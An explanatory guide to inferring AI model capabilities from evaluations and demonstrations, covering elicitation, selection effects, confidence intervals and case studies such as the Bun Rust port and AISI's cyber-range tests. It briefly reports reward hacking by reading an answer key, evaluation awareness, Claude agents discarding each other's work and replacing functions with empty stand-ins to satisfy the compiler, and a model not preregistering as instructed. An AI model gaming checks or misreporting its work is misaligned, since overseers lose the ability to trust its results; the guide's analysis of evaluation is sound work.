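# How to judge the capabilities of general-purpose AI models from evaluation reports and demonstrations

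## Capability claims and the reports that support them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a general-purpose AI model, roughly, as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, where the same model translates letters, writes computer programs, answers questions about medicines and drafts contracts. Companies considering buying access to such a model, researchers studying it and governments worried about its misuse all need to know what it can do, and they have two kinds of evidence. An evaluation report states the tasks, conditions, scoring and results of a systematic test of a model. A demonstration is one or a few chosen examples of a model's behaviour, shown without the full set of attempts they came from. In both cases, the reader has to infer the model's capability from some of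 its behaviour.

The inference is easier for narrower software. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, give the example of an algorithm that detects a rare disease. Its usefulness depends on how well it finds the disease and avoids false alarms among the patients on whom doctors will use it, so those are the things to measure. A general-purpose model has no single job of this kind. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points out that users can combine tasks at will, such as solving an equation through Latin poetry, and that the number of test items needed for a given coverage rises exponentially with the number of ways in which tasks can vary. If tasks vary in ten respects, with three settings for each, there are 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 kinds of task. With twenty respects, there are about 3.5 billion.

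Testers also cannot assume that a model that passes hard cases will pass easier, untested ones. Burden imagines the chess computer Deep Blue beating a world champion and then losing to an amateur, and asks whether it would still count as good at chess. Any test of a general-purpose model covers a small sample of its possible uses, and a claim about uses outside that sample is a prediction.

### One success, a success rate and an ability

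Suppose a model is asked to read an email thread and work out when the people in it have agreed to meet. Someone who has watched it try might report any of the following.

- "It did this once."
- "It does this in 84% of runs, on threads of this kind, with this prompt and these tools."
- "It can do this."

People switch between these claims in conversation, but each needs different evidence. Here $p(C)$ is the probability that a run, meaning one attempt at one task, succeeds under conditions $C$. "It did this once" shows only that $p(C)$ was above zero that day. "It does this in 84% of runs" is an estimate of $p(C)$ for conditions that the speaker has named. "It can do this" includes neither a rate nor any conditions, and its meaning takes some work to determine.

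Saying that a model can do a task implies that it succeeds with some reliability, not merely that its chance of success is above zero. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each next fragment of text at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including the right meeting time or a correct proof of a hard theorem, yet hardly anyone would conclude that it can prove theorems. A selected example shows only that success is possible, so it is weaker evidence of a capability than a success rate.

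Failures need the same caution. Harding and Sharadin's other character is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Even if he can, he will still misjudge vases in a badly lit room. Similarly, a different prompt can raise a language model's score considerably without any change to the model. A single failed item is even weaker evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that the cause may be ambiguous wording or software that misread the answer.

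Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they take no view on whether models are agents. They reject the idea, which they suspect most machine-learning practitioners work with, that a model can do something if there are *some* conditions under which it does it reliably. A model instructed to answer 57 to whatever comes next will reliably give the right answer to 23 + 34, but this doesn't show whether it can add. Likewise, Kevin could get a perfect score by picking out the battered vases if the forgeries happened to be the battered ones.

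How much reliability is enough depends on the task. Harding and Sharadin allow that a single occurrence of hate speech in any situation may be a concern, while 84% reliability is far too low for payroll. Saying that a model "can" do something is a general claim that doesn't predict its next attempt, just as a baseball player who can hit a home run may well miss the next pitch. The word is usable if the conditions are stated with it, and in that sense a capability is what a model can do under those conditions.

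### What a model can do and what it usually does

A model may be able to do something but seldom do it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. The two need different measurements, a point that *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) develops mathematically. On a capability scale, more ability means more success, but either too much or too little of a trait such as risk aversion can hurt performance on a task. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* therefore scores traits from −3 to +3 and gives each test item an interval with a lower and an upper bound.

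The difference matters even for the meeting emails. Suppose a model replies to every thread with a polite offer to update the calendar and never names the date. It scores zero because of this habit, but one more sentence in the prompt might bring out a correct date nearly every time. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get a model's best performance in a test. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union that work together on measuring AI, warns that poor elicitation can lead evaluators to miss abilities that a model doesn't display under its default settings. It can also lead them to overstate the model's ability, if they tune their prompts on the same items that produce the final score. The guide counts such tuning among the most common and consequential mistakes.

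Because a model's score depends on its settings and prompts, a low score under default settings is poor evidence that the model can't do the task. Ordinary users also may not get the results that testers reached after a month of prompt-tuning.

### What an evaluation report contains

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a large number of evaluations to identify the parts they have in common. The table below lists the parts that matter most to a reader, and its right-hand column describes an invented test of the email task.

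| Part | What it is | In the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model, and the service that runs it | Model M, release of 1 June, through its developer's paid interface |
| Items | The individual questions or tasks | 50 email threads, each ending in one agreed meeting |
| Harness | The software around the model: prompts, tools, memory and limits | A two-sentence instruction, a calendar tool, no web access |
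| Runs | The model's attempts at the items | 4 for each thread, 200 in all |
| Grader | Whatever decides that a run passed: an answer key, a program, a person or another model | A program that compares date and hour with an answer key |
| Baseline | The result of people or of another system on the same items | Two office assistants, with 95 right answers out of 100 |
| Result | The score | 168 passes in 200 runs, or 84% |

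The 50 threads together with the scoring rule make a benchmark: a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. (Usage varies. NAAIMES itself says "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, where many others say "benchmark".)

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function, which takes in a list of text fragments and gives every possible next fragment a score. They treat everything else as conditions, including the rule for choosing a fragment, the developer's hidden instructions and the filters on inputs and outputs. Customers usually get all of this in one package under one name. According to NAAIMES, different providers may also serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, so it recommends that evaluators record the provider along with the model version, the settings and the complete logs. Without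 these records, nobody else can try to replicate the result.

The 84% also depends on how the evaluator combines the runs. Suppose the model was right all four times on 35 threads, never right on 4, and right some of the time on the other 11. The average over runs is 84%. An evaluator who counts a thread as solved if any of the four attempts succeeded will report 92% (46 of 50 threads), while one who requires all four to succeed will report 70% (35 of 50). All three figures are correct and come from the same 200 runs. The 84% describes a typical attempt, the 92% suits a user who can check several answers and keep the good one, and the 70% suits a user who can't check any.

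The baseline helps readers judge how good a score is. Burden observes that a system that scores 80% may not be very good, because the items may be trivially easy. Here two office assistants scored 95%, so the model did worse than the people whose work it might take over. Some reports express the result itself in human terms, such as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate such as 50%.

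### Who publishes evaluation reports

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a long document that includes their own test results. They have the best access to the model, but also the most to gain from a favourable reading. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, complains that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish results from tests of dangerous capabilities, on which their models often do well, but usually don't explain why those results should indicate safety. The post criticises the companies' reasoning, and the results themselves may be sound.

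Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit organisation METR, have no model to sell, though they often depend on the developer for access to the model and time to test it. The owner of a benchmark may also keep a leaderboard, a page that lists many models' results side by side. A leaderboard is useful for comparing models if they were tested with the same harness, but it seldom shows why a model failed. Government institutes also test models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, has evaluated leading models in partnership with American AI organisations. It used that experience to draft guidance on benchmark testing, which it announced in January 2026 in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

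These kinds of reports overlap. A system card may quote an outside evaluator or include a leaderboard score, so it's worth finding out who ran each test as well as who published the document.

### From a score to a claim

Steph Batalis, a biochemist by training, works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) proposes that people read AI evaluations as her graduate-school journal club read laboratory papers, by asking what was actually measured and what claims that supports. For example, a paper might claim that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it. But if the experiment measured only the amount of protein, the cells might instead be breaking it down faster. Her AI example is a multiple-choice test. Many people who couldn't name the capital of Laos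 unaided would pick it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane, so choosing the right answer and recalling it are different evidence about what someone knows.

Batalis adds that none of this is a criticism of the tests. A sound result can fail to support a broad claim because the claim is about something else. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) similarly compares what is claimed with what was tested. The mismatch is common in academic work too. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of papers that evaluate AI, classed 52.5% of them as making claims about AI in general rather than about the particular models tested. Some of those papers may have tested a broad range of strong models and others a single weak one, but the count doesn't distinguish between them.

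In the invented test, 168 of 200 runs ended in a date and hour that matched the key, which answers Batalis's first question. Her second question takes longer to answer, because going from that score to a decision to let the model run a company's calendar requires three inferences.

If the score reflects performance under the test's conditions, the model should get about 84% on further threads of the same sort with the same harness. With only fifty threads, luck affects the score. The grader may also be wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examined five widely used set-ups for testing AI agents (models that act through tools) and found that none had an assessment of its grading that the paper's method could quantify. The model may also have passed without doing the task. If the calendar tool can open a folder containing the answer key, a model that reads the key will score very well.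 This is reward hacking, obtaining a high score by exploiting the scoring. Or the threads may come from a public archive that was part of the model's training data, which is called contamination. The usual protection is held-out items, which the test's makers keep from developers and the public.

Next comes the step from performance to ability: the model can work out from correspondence what people have arranged. Jo and Wilson argue that a score is never a direct measurement of this, and they write out what stands in between. For item $i$,

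$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the observed score, $\theta_i$ the model's underlying level on that item and $\epsilon_i$ pure chance. The middle terms are the effects of the item's phrasing, of settings such as the amount of randomness in the output, and of context such as the developer's instructions. Classical test theory, which psychologists built for people, has only $\theta$ and $\epsilon$. More runs average the chance away. They do nothing about the middle terms, which push every run on an item in the same direction so long as the evaluator keeps the phrasing and the harness as they are.

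A different description of what the model is doing may also fit the result. If the agreed date is the last date mentioned in 42 of the 50 threads, a program that simply copies the last date will also score 84%, without working out what was agreed. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is named for.

The last step is to infer performance in use from ability, though nearly everything changes between the test and actual use. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, suggests describing both the test and the intended use under the same five headings: the object under evaluation, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The test evaluated a model, but the office uses it with a mail program and an employee who may or may not check the entries. The real threads include meetings that somebody moved by telephone.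 The outcome that counts is a missed appointment, and next spring the developer may replace the model under the same name. Models also sometimes behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Tests of people working with a model come closer to actual use. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* describes some that compare how often users complete a task with and without the model.

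Each of these inferences can fail, and Reynolds's main point is that they can also fail together even when each holds separately. In his example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. A separate finding is that lawyers who review a legal-research product's drafts catch 99% of the invented citations. If the product overlooks the controlling case on 20% of requests, a fifth of the memos go out defective, because the omission creates no false citation for the lawyers to catch. Both findings remain true, but multiplying them would wrongly suggest that about 89% of the finished memos are sound. The example is hypothetical, but sellers of legal-research tools did advertise them as free of hallucinations (invented content) on the grounds that the tools retrieved from trusted databases. Reynolds cites a preregistered 2025 evaluation that found hallucinations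 on more than 17% of queries for products from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

A company that cares only about its own calendar can run the assistant on a few hundred of its own message threads, have staff check the entries, and decide from the results without making any claim about the model's ability. Reynolds calls this replacement. The results support that company's decision, but they don't show whether the model can work out arrangements from anyone else's correspondence.

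## What a single demonstration can show

One genuine success refutes the claim that a model can't do a task. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used a Claude model to rewrite Bun, a large program, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, disliked almost everything about the project, but he admitted in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that he hadn't thought the technology was good enough and that Sumner had done it anyway. That one case rightly changed his mind, but a single success shows very little about whether a model succeeds 5% or 90% of the time.

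How much a success proves also depends on how easily it could have happened without the ability. Someone who guesses a meeting time from five working days with eight possible hours each will be right about once in 40 tries, so one correct answer is only modest evidence that a model understood the emails. Luck can't explain a long output that is hard to get right, such as a million lines of working code. The remaining doubts are about who helped, where the output came from and whether it is correct.

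A single failure refutes the claim that the model always succeeds, but it doesn't necessarily show that the model lacks the ability, because the test conditions may have caused the failure. Linguists make a similar distinction between competence, what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, what the speaker says on some occasion. For example, a tired speaker may garble a sentence while still knowing the grammar.

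*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes several failures of this sort in detail. Sumner had many copies of Claude working in parallel on the same files. About two minutes into the first full run, they began to issue commands that shelved or discarded one another's unfinished work. He had the instructions changed to forbid those commands, and the work resumed. Later he asked for code that the Rust compiler would accept, and the copies replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. A new rule for the copies that reviewed the code stopped this within a few hours. Anyone who had given up at either point might have reported that the model couldn't do the job.

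If someone blames the prompt for every failure, no failure will ever count as evidence against the model. To test that explanation, an evaluator can change the suspected condition and run the task again, as Sumner did. If the model keeps failing after people have tried sensible prompts, tools and budgets, it becomes more likely that the model can't do the task, though this is never proven because nobody can try every prompt. The original failure still matters if the second run succeeds. In both of Sumner's examples, a person noticed the problem and worked out a remedy, so the examples are evidence that the model can do the work with an expert watching, and also that it may go badly wrong without one.

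### The effect of selection

People mostly show demonstrations that worked, so a success is stronger evidence when the presenter announced a single attempt beforehand. Compare a model that succeeds in 90% of runs with one that succeeds in 5%. A success on a single attempt announced beforehand is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely with the better model. A viewer who had thought the two models equally likely should now be about 95% confident that this is the better one.

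Now suppose that the presenter quietly makes $n$ attempts and shows one success if there is any. The better model will supply one with probability $1 - 0.1^n$ and the worse one with probability $1 - 0.95^n$, assuming that the attempts are independent. The evidence in favour of the better model is the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{1 - 0.1^n}{1 - 0.95^n}$$

| Attempts made | Chance that the 5% model yields a success to show | Odds in favour of the 90% model | Confidence in the 90% model, starting from 50% |
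|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 to 1 | 82% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 to 1 | 61% |
| 50 | 92% | 1.08 to 1 | 52% |

With 50 attempts, the demonstration is nearly worthless for telling the models apart. The viewer sees exactly the same video in every row.

Usually the viewer doesn't know $n$. Someone who thinks it equally likely that the presenter tried once or 50 times should average the two cases, which gives 0.95/0.487, or about 2 to 1. A presenter who succeeded at the first attempt therefore loses most of the credit by not saying so. If the presenter reports all 50 attempts, the viewer can estimate a success rate, with uncertainty that depends on the number of runs.

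This can happen without anyone hiding anything. If 50 people each try the same task once and only those pleased with the result post about it, their readers are in the same position as someone shown the best of 50 attempts. Choosing among tasks has a similar effect. A presenter who tries a poem, a spreadsheet and a game, then shows only the game, is showing one of three attempts to produce something impressive.

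Showing only successful runs can make a model that succeeds 5% of the time look like one that succeeds 90% of the time, but it does much less to weaken the evidence that the model can do the task at all. If a model without the ability would succeed once in a million runs, 50 attempts raise its chance of at least one success to only about one in 20,000.

### What makes a demonstration strong

A presenter can do a good deal to make one example worth more:

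- Fix the task, and what will count as success, before the first run. Lampa (2026), in *We need more science in the judgment of AI*, warns that people who don't do this will adapt their expectations to whatever comes out.
- Count the attempts, including the abandoned ones.
- Disclose the human help. Writing the prompt is help, and so is picking the best of several outputs or telling the model that its last answer was wrong.
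- Choose an output that other people can check.
- Find out whether the answer already existed, either in the model's training data or in material that someone gave it.

Lampa illustrates the last point with computer games that models write from one prompt, which people often post excitedly on X. The internet is full of code for such games, so he argues that a success reveals more about the training data than about the model's ability to produce anything new. His argument is fair if the claim is about originality, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants a playable copy of a familiar game.

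### Sumner's port of Bun

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. It contained 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner wanted to move it to Rust because the Rust compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing leaks and crashes. He completed the port in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

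Sumner judged the port by tests that Bun already had. They are written in TypeScript, so he could run the same tests on the old program and the new one. He merged the new code only after every test had passed on every platform. On one version of Linux, there were 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks, and he reports that he skipped or deleted no tests.

Readers can't know how many other people tried a large port with the same model and gave up. Sumner describes his false starts openly, but his port began as a week-long experiment that he didn't expect to work, and people seldom write blog posts about such experiments when they fail.

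Claude had considerable human help with the port. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in the Zig code should map to Rust, and tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For most of the 11 days he watched the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude were writing code or checking it for faults, and the whole port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks others could repeat the process if they had a motivated engineer who knew the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and the willingness to spend a lot on an uncertain result. Any statement of what the port demonstrated should include these conditions, since the port is no evidence that a newcomer could get the same result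 by asking for it.

Outsiders can check at least part of the result. Willison (2026) searched the published program file of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files. This convinced him that the new Bun was already running on users' computers.

Kelley's most interesting objection is that the tests had missed the bugs that drove Sumner away from Zig, so people shouldn't trust them to catch the bugs in a million lines of new code, which he calls "unreviewed slop". Sumner would dispute "unreviewed", since other copies of Claude examined the code and he read a lot of it himself. But Kelley has a point, because by July Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all of which his team had fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Rust's release builds left out an instruction that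 Zig had always carried out, which broke live updating in some web projects during development. A September update, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), fixed 202 issues, but that total doesn't separate the port's mistakes from older ones.

The tests are good evidence that the new program does what they cover. They are weaker evidence that it has no new bugs, and Sumner doesn't claim it has none. He says the new version fixes 128 bugs reproducible in the last Zig version, which counts in favour of the port as engineering, whatever one thinks of the tests.

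The old code specified the new code almost line by line, so the port shows little about whether Claude can design a program like Bun. The port's success may not even carry over to other ports. Lampa reports that a group translating bioinformatics software into Rust stopped having language models translate the code directly, because the models got too many unusual cases wrong. The group now uses the models to write a conventional program that does the translating.

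### Anthropic's enzyme discovery

In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic announced on 23 September that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. The new system involves reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptase genes and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a string of short repeats next to a reverse transcriptase gene in viruses that infect bacteria. This arrangement resembles CRISPR.

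The task was very open. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes the prompt as asking for "interesting new examples" of the enzyme, and many findings could have met that description. This is a normal way to begin in biology, where the purpose of a search is to pick out the oddest result among many. But that result may be odd by chance or do nothing useful, so it then needs tests of its own. Anthropic's early experiments suggest that the system might be programmable, as CRISPR is, but nobody yet knows what it does. Scripps News also reports that Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who had no part in the work, called the results very interesting but said that they didn't demonstrate gene editing. Anthropic also called this one of its first research programmes, and it would help to know how the others went.

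It's difficult to judge how much the scientists helped. They supplied five known enzymes as examples and carried out all the laboratory experiments. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026, first published in the New York Times) notes that they didn't describe their exact prompts. A prompt that suggested viruses or mentioned repeats would have been a large hint.

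Most of the controversy is about novelty. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He first came across them in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers them. The group hadn't published its findings, but its members had used Claude regularly for the last three of those years, and Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with it. He also said that his group had identified the neighbouring RNA genes more than a year earlier, partly by analysing data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic's agents also used.

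It seems fairly clear that scientists already knew about the system. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that many people in the field knew about it. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier *publication*. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* adds that Anthropic acknowledged earlier research on the enzyme and claimed credit for recognising the pattern of repeats beside it. Mestre says his group had already found that pattern.

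Whether Claude learned any of this from Mestre is still unresolved. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. The New York Times looked at messages and other records that seemed to show that Claude was extensively involved in Mestre's research. These records support his account of what he shared, but they can't show that any of it reached the later model. Mestre said he couldn't be sure and that coincidences happen. Some mathematicians have a similar worry about a result that OpenAI announced.

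The agents' full logs would help show what led them to the repeats. Somebody could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first mentioned the repeats. If that model found them too, Mestre's conversations couldn't be the explanation, and his group's work would become independent confirmation that the pattern is real. If it didn't, the result would be ambiguous, because an older model is probably also weaker.

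Even on Mestre's account, Claude's agents can work through an enormous database and find something that specialists want to investigate. The dispute is over whether Claude did this "on its own", and Anthropic hasn't yet published enough evidence to show that it did.

### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tested Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch in November 2026. He described the trials in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, and concluded that the model was "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he meant an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a handful of tasks, and the tasks differ a lot in the conclusions they can support.

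In his first trial, he asked for "the most impressive thing" he could share with his readers and got a video in one attempt. He was delighted, but the prompt left the choice of task to the model, and his only standard for success was his own reaction.

The keyboard trial is much better evidence. Mollick owned a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick, and asked the model to turn it into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of the two applications that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colours and read the controls, and wrote six games, all on the first try. Anyone with the keyboard can check whether the games work. Lampa's worry about familiar games applies to one of the six, the well-known memory game Simon, but hardly to controlling the undocumented hardware.

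Mollick also told the model to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before the official call for bids. To produce the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick, who is well placed to judge, thought the plan was as good as impressive student work at the end of a semester. He then stopped the trial, partly because he feared the business would charge customers without giving them something of quality. The trial shows that the model can write a plausible business plan and produce sample issues. As Mollick points out, we don't know whether it can run the business.

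A third task was to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, in a form that people would enjoy. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells, so Mollick had to give more feedback. The model made each correction in only minutes, but it hadn't noticed any of the problems itself. Mollick and other AI models found no major errors in the finished website. Mollick wonders whether the problems came from a weakness of the model, a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted. One trial isn't enough to separate these explanations. A first step would be to repeat the task with a more precise brief and see whether the problems came back.

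Mollick also asked for an original research paper and told the model to preregister its hypothesis and methods, which means filing them publicly before seeing the results. The paper estimated that registrations of new companies rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. On a first read, he thought it was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the model did not preregister the study. It kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after it had earlier results. The paper was 182 pages long, and no human had fully checked it.

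That makes the paper a much weaker demonstration than the keyboard. With the keyboard, the user sees when a game doesn't work, but a paper with an elegant design and a neat finding can contain a data mistake that nobody notices for a year. To his credit, Mollick told readers about the missing preregistration and the unchecked results.

Mollick and Sumner also estimate how much human work the model saved. Mollick thinks the Auden website and the paper would each have taken months, and Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to port Bun. These may be good guesses, but nobody did the same work without AI for comparison. People can misjudge even their own speed, as software developers did in a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. There is even less evidence to correct an expert's estimate of a project that nobody carried out.

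### What anecdotes are good for

A benchmark can only test what its makers thought to include. Probably none of them thought to ask a model to reprogram a novelty keyboard, and before May 2026 few people would have paid for a test that involved porting half a million lines of code. People who play with a new model find such abilities early, and find failures too. Mollick's trouble with the Auden course suggests that the model may be poor at detecting when its own work is dull. Someone could now test that hypothesis on a few dozen websites.

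Lampa accepts this use of anecdotes. He says that looking around for interesting results can be a great way to generate hypotheses, and objects only when people treat the search as a test. Confirming a hypothesis requires new cases, because the observer picked the original observation for fitting it.

A single success is sometimes enough to act on. If a model has broken into a bank's network once, the bank has to respond whether the break-in took one attempt or a thousand. The number of attempts helps in estimating how likely a second break-in is, but the bank should fix the vulnerability without waiting for that estimate.

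For less urgent decisions, people can use a demonstration to decide what to test. Prisma, which was building a service to run customers' applications, had run into memory leaks in the old version of Bun and database connections that didn't recover after a pause. When the Rust version appeared, Prisma tested it against the faults it had already found, and the new version handled them all. Prisma therefore didn't have to rely on Sumner's account or the number of lines. It only needed to know whether it could run its service on the new Bun. Its tests don't establish that the port is free of bugs or that Claude could port another program.

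## Success rates and their uncertainty

Anyone who knows how many runs a model made and how many succeeded can estimate its success rate. For $s$ successes in $n$ runs, the estimate is $\hat p = s/n$. Another batch of runs would probably give a somewhat different figure, and the standard error measures how much such figures typically vary:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

A run that scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has a variance of $p(1-p)$. The average of $n$ independent runs has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$, and the square root of that is the standard error, which is in the same units as the score. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller (2024) urged evaluators to report the standard error and the number of questions beside every score. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

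Suppose the invented email test had used one run on each of its 50 threads, and the model had got 42 right. Its score would be 84%, with a standard error of 5.2 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 94%. If many evaluators repeated the test with fresh threads of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the model's true success rate. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many threads.

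The interval allows only for luck, and not for a faulty grader or a change of harness.

### Rates close to 0% or 100%

The simple formula is unreliable when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model fails all ten of its runs, $\hat p$ and the standard error are both 0, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never succeeds. After 49 successes in 50 runs, the interval extends from 94% to an impossible 102%. The formula calculates the spread from the observed rate, which may be far from the true rate when there are few runs or when successes or failures are rare.

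The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. His method considers every possible true rate $p$, calculates the standard error from that $p$, and keeps the rates for which the observed result lies within 1.96 standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with $z = 1.96$, gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

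| Successes | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 49 of 50 | 94% to 102% | 90% to 99.6% |

For a model that has never succeeded, there is a rule that needs no calculator. A model with success rate $p$ fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives almost exactly $3/n$ when $n$ is large. So no successes in 100 runs leaves a success rate of up to about 3% plausible, and getting the bound down to 1% takes about 300 runs. With ten runs the rule gives 30%, a little above the exact 26%. (Wilson's 28% differs because his interval guards against errors in both directions.)

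The same rule applies to a perfect record. An assistant that made no mistakes in 100 test bookings may still get up to 3% of bookings wrong, or up to 30 a month in an office that makes 1,000.

### Three successes in ten, then six

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests how well models can attack computer networks. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated corporate network that a model must take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, meaning a later saved version of the same model, succeeded in 6 of 10.

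The observed rate doubled, but the difference could be due to luck. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance, without the approximations that fail in small samples. It assumes that the checkpoints are equally good and that the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs. There are 167,960 ways to place nine successes, and the earlier checkpoint gets three or fewer in 31,060 of them, or 18%. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction raises the probability to 37%. A gap this large would therefore be common between two equally good checkpoints, so the doubling alone doesn't establish an improvement.

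These results don't establish that the checkpoints are equal either. Combining their Wilson intervals suggests that the change in success rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 60. Someone who initially considered every success rate equally likely for each checkpoint should now be about 90% confident that the newer one is better. That makes it reasonable to bet on the newer checkpoint, but it is weak support for announcing that the model's ability has doubled. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need between 40 and 50 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

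AISI had other reasons to think the newer checkpoint was stronger. That checkpoint also solved a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier checkpoint had not completed it. If the earlier one also had ten attempts, the change from zero to three would give a Fisher probability of 21%, which is again inconclusive on its own, though two changes in the same direction are more persuasive than one.

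The number of steps completed would also help, because a run that stopped at step 31 and one that stopped at step 2 both count as failures. The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, against 16 for the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI plots these averages with a shaded band from the lowest to the highest result among the runs. Readers could easily mistake this band for a confidence interval, but it tends to widen as an evaluator adds runs, while a confidence interval narrows.

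### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models take the same benchmark, the results contain more information than the two scores. Suppose that model A solves 400 of 500 items and model B solves 415, or 80% and 83%. An evaluator who treats the scores as independent combines their standard errors:

$$\text{SE}_{B-A} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2} = 2.45 \text{ points}$$

Model B's lead is then 3 ± 4.8 points, and model A may well be the better one.

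Much of that uncertainty concerns whether the benchmark happened to contain easy or hard items, but both models faced the same items. A paired comparison removes this shared luck by taking the difference on each item. Where both models pass or both fail, the difference is zero. Suppose that they disagree on only 35 items, of which B alone solves 25 and A alone solves 10. The standard error of the difference is now

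$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{500}\left[\frac{25+10}{500} - \left(\frac{25-10}{500}\right)^2\right]} = 1.18 \text{ points}$$

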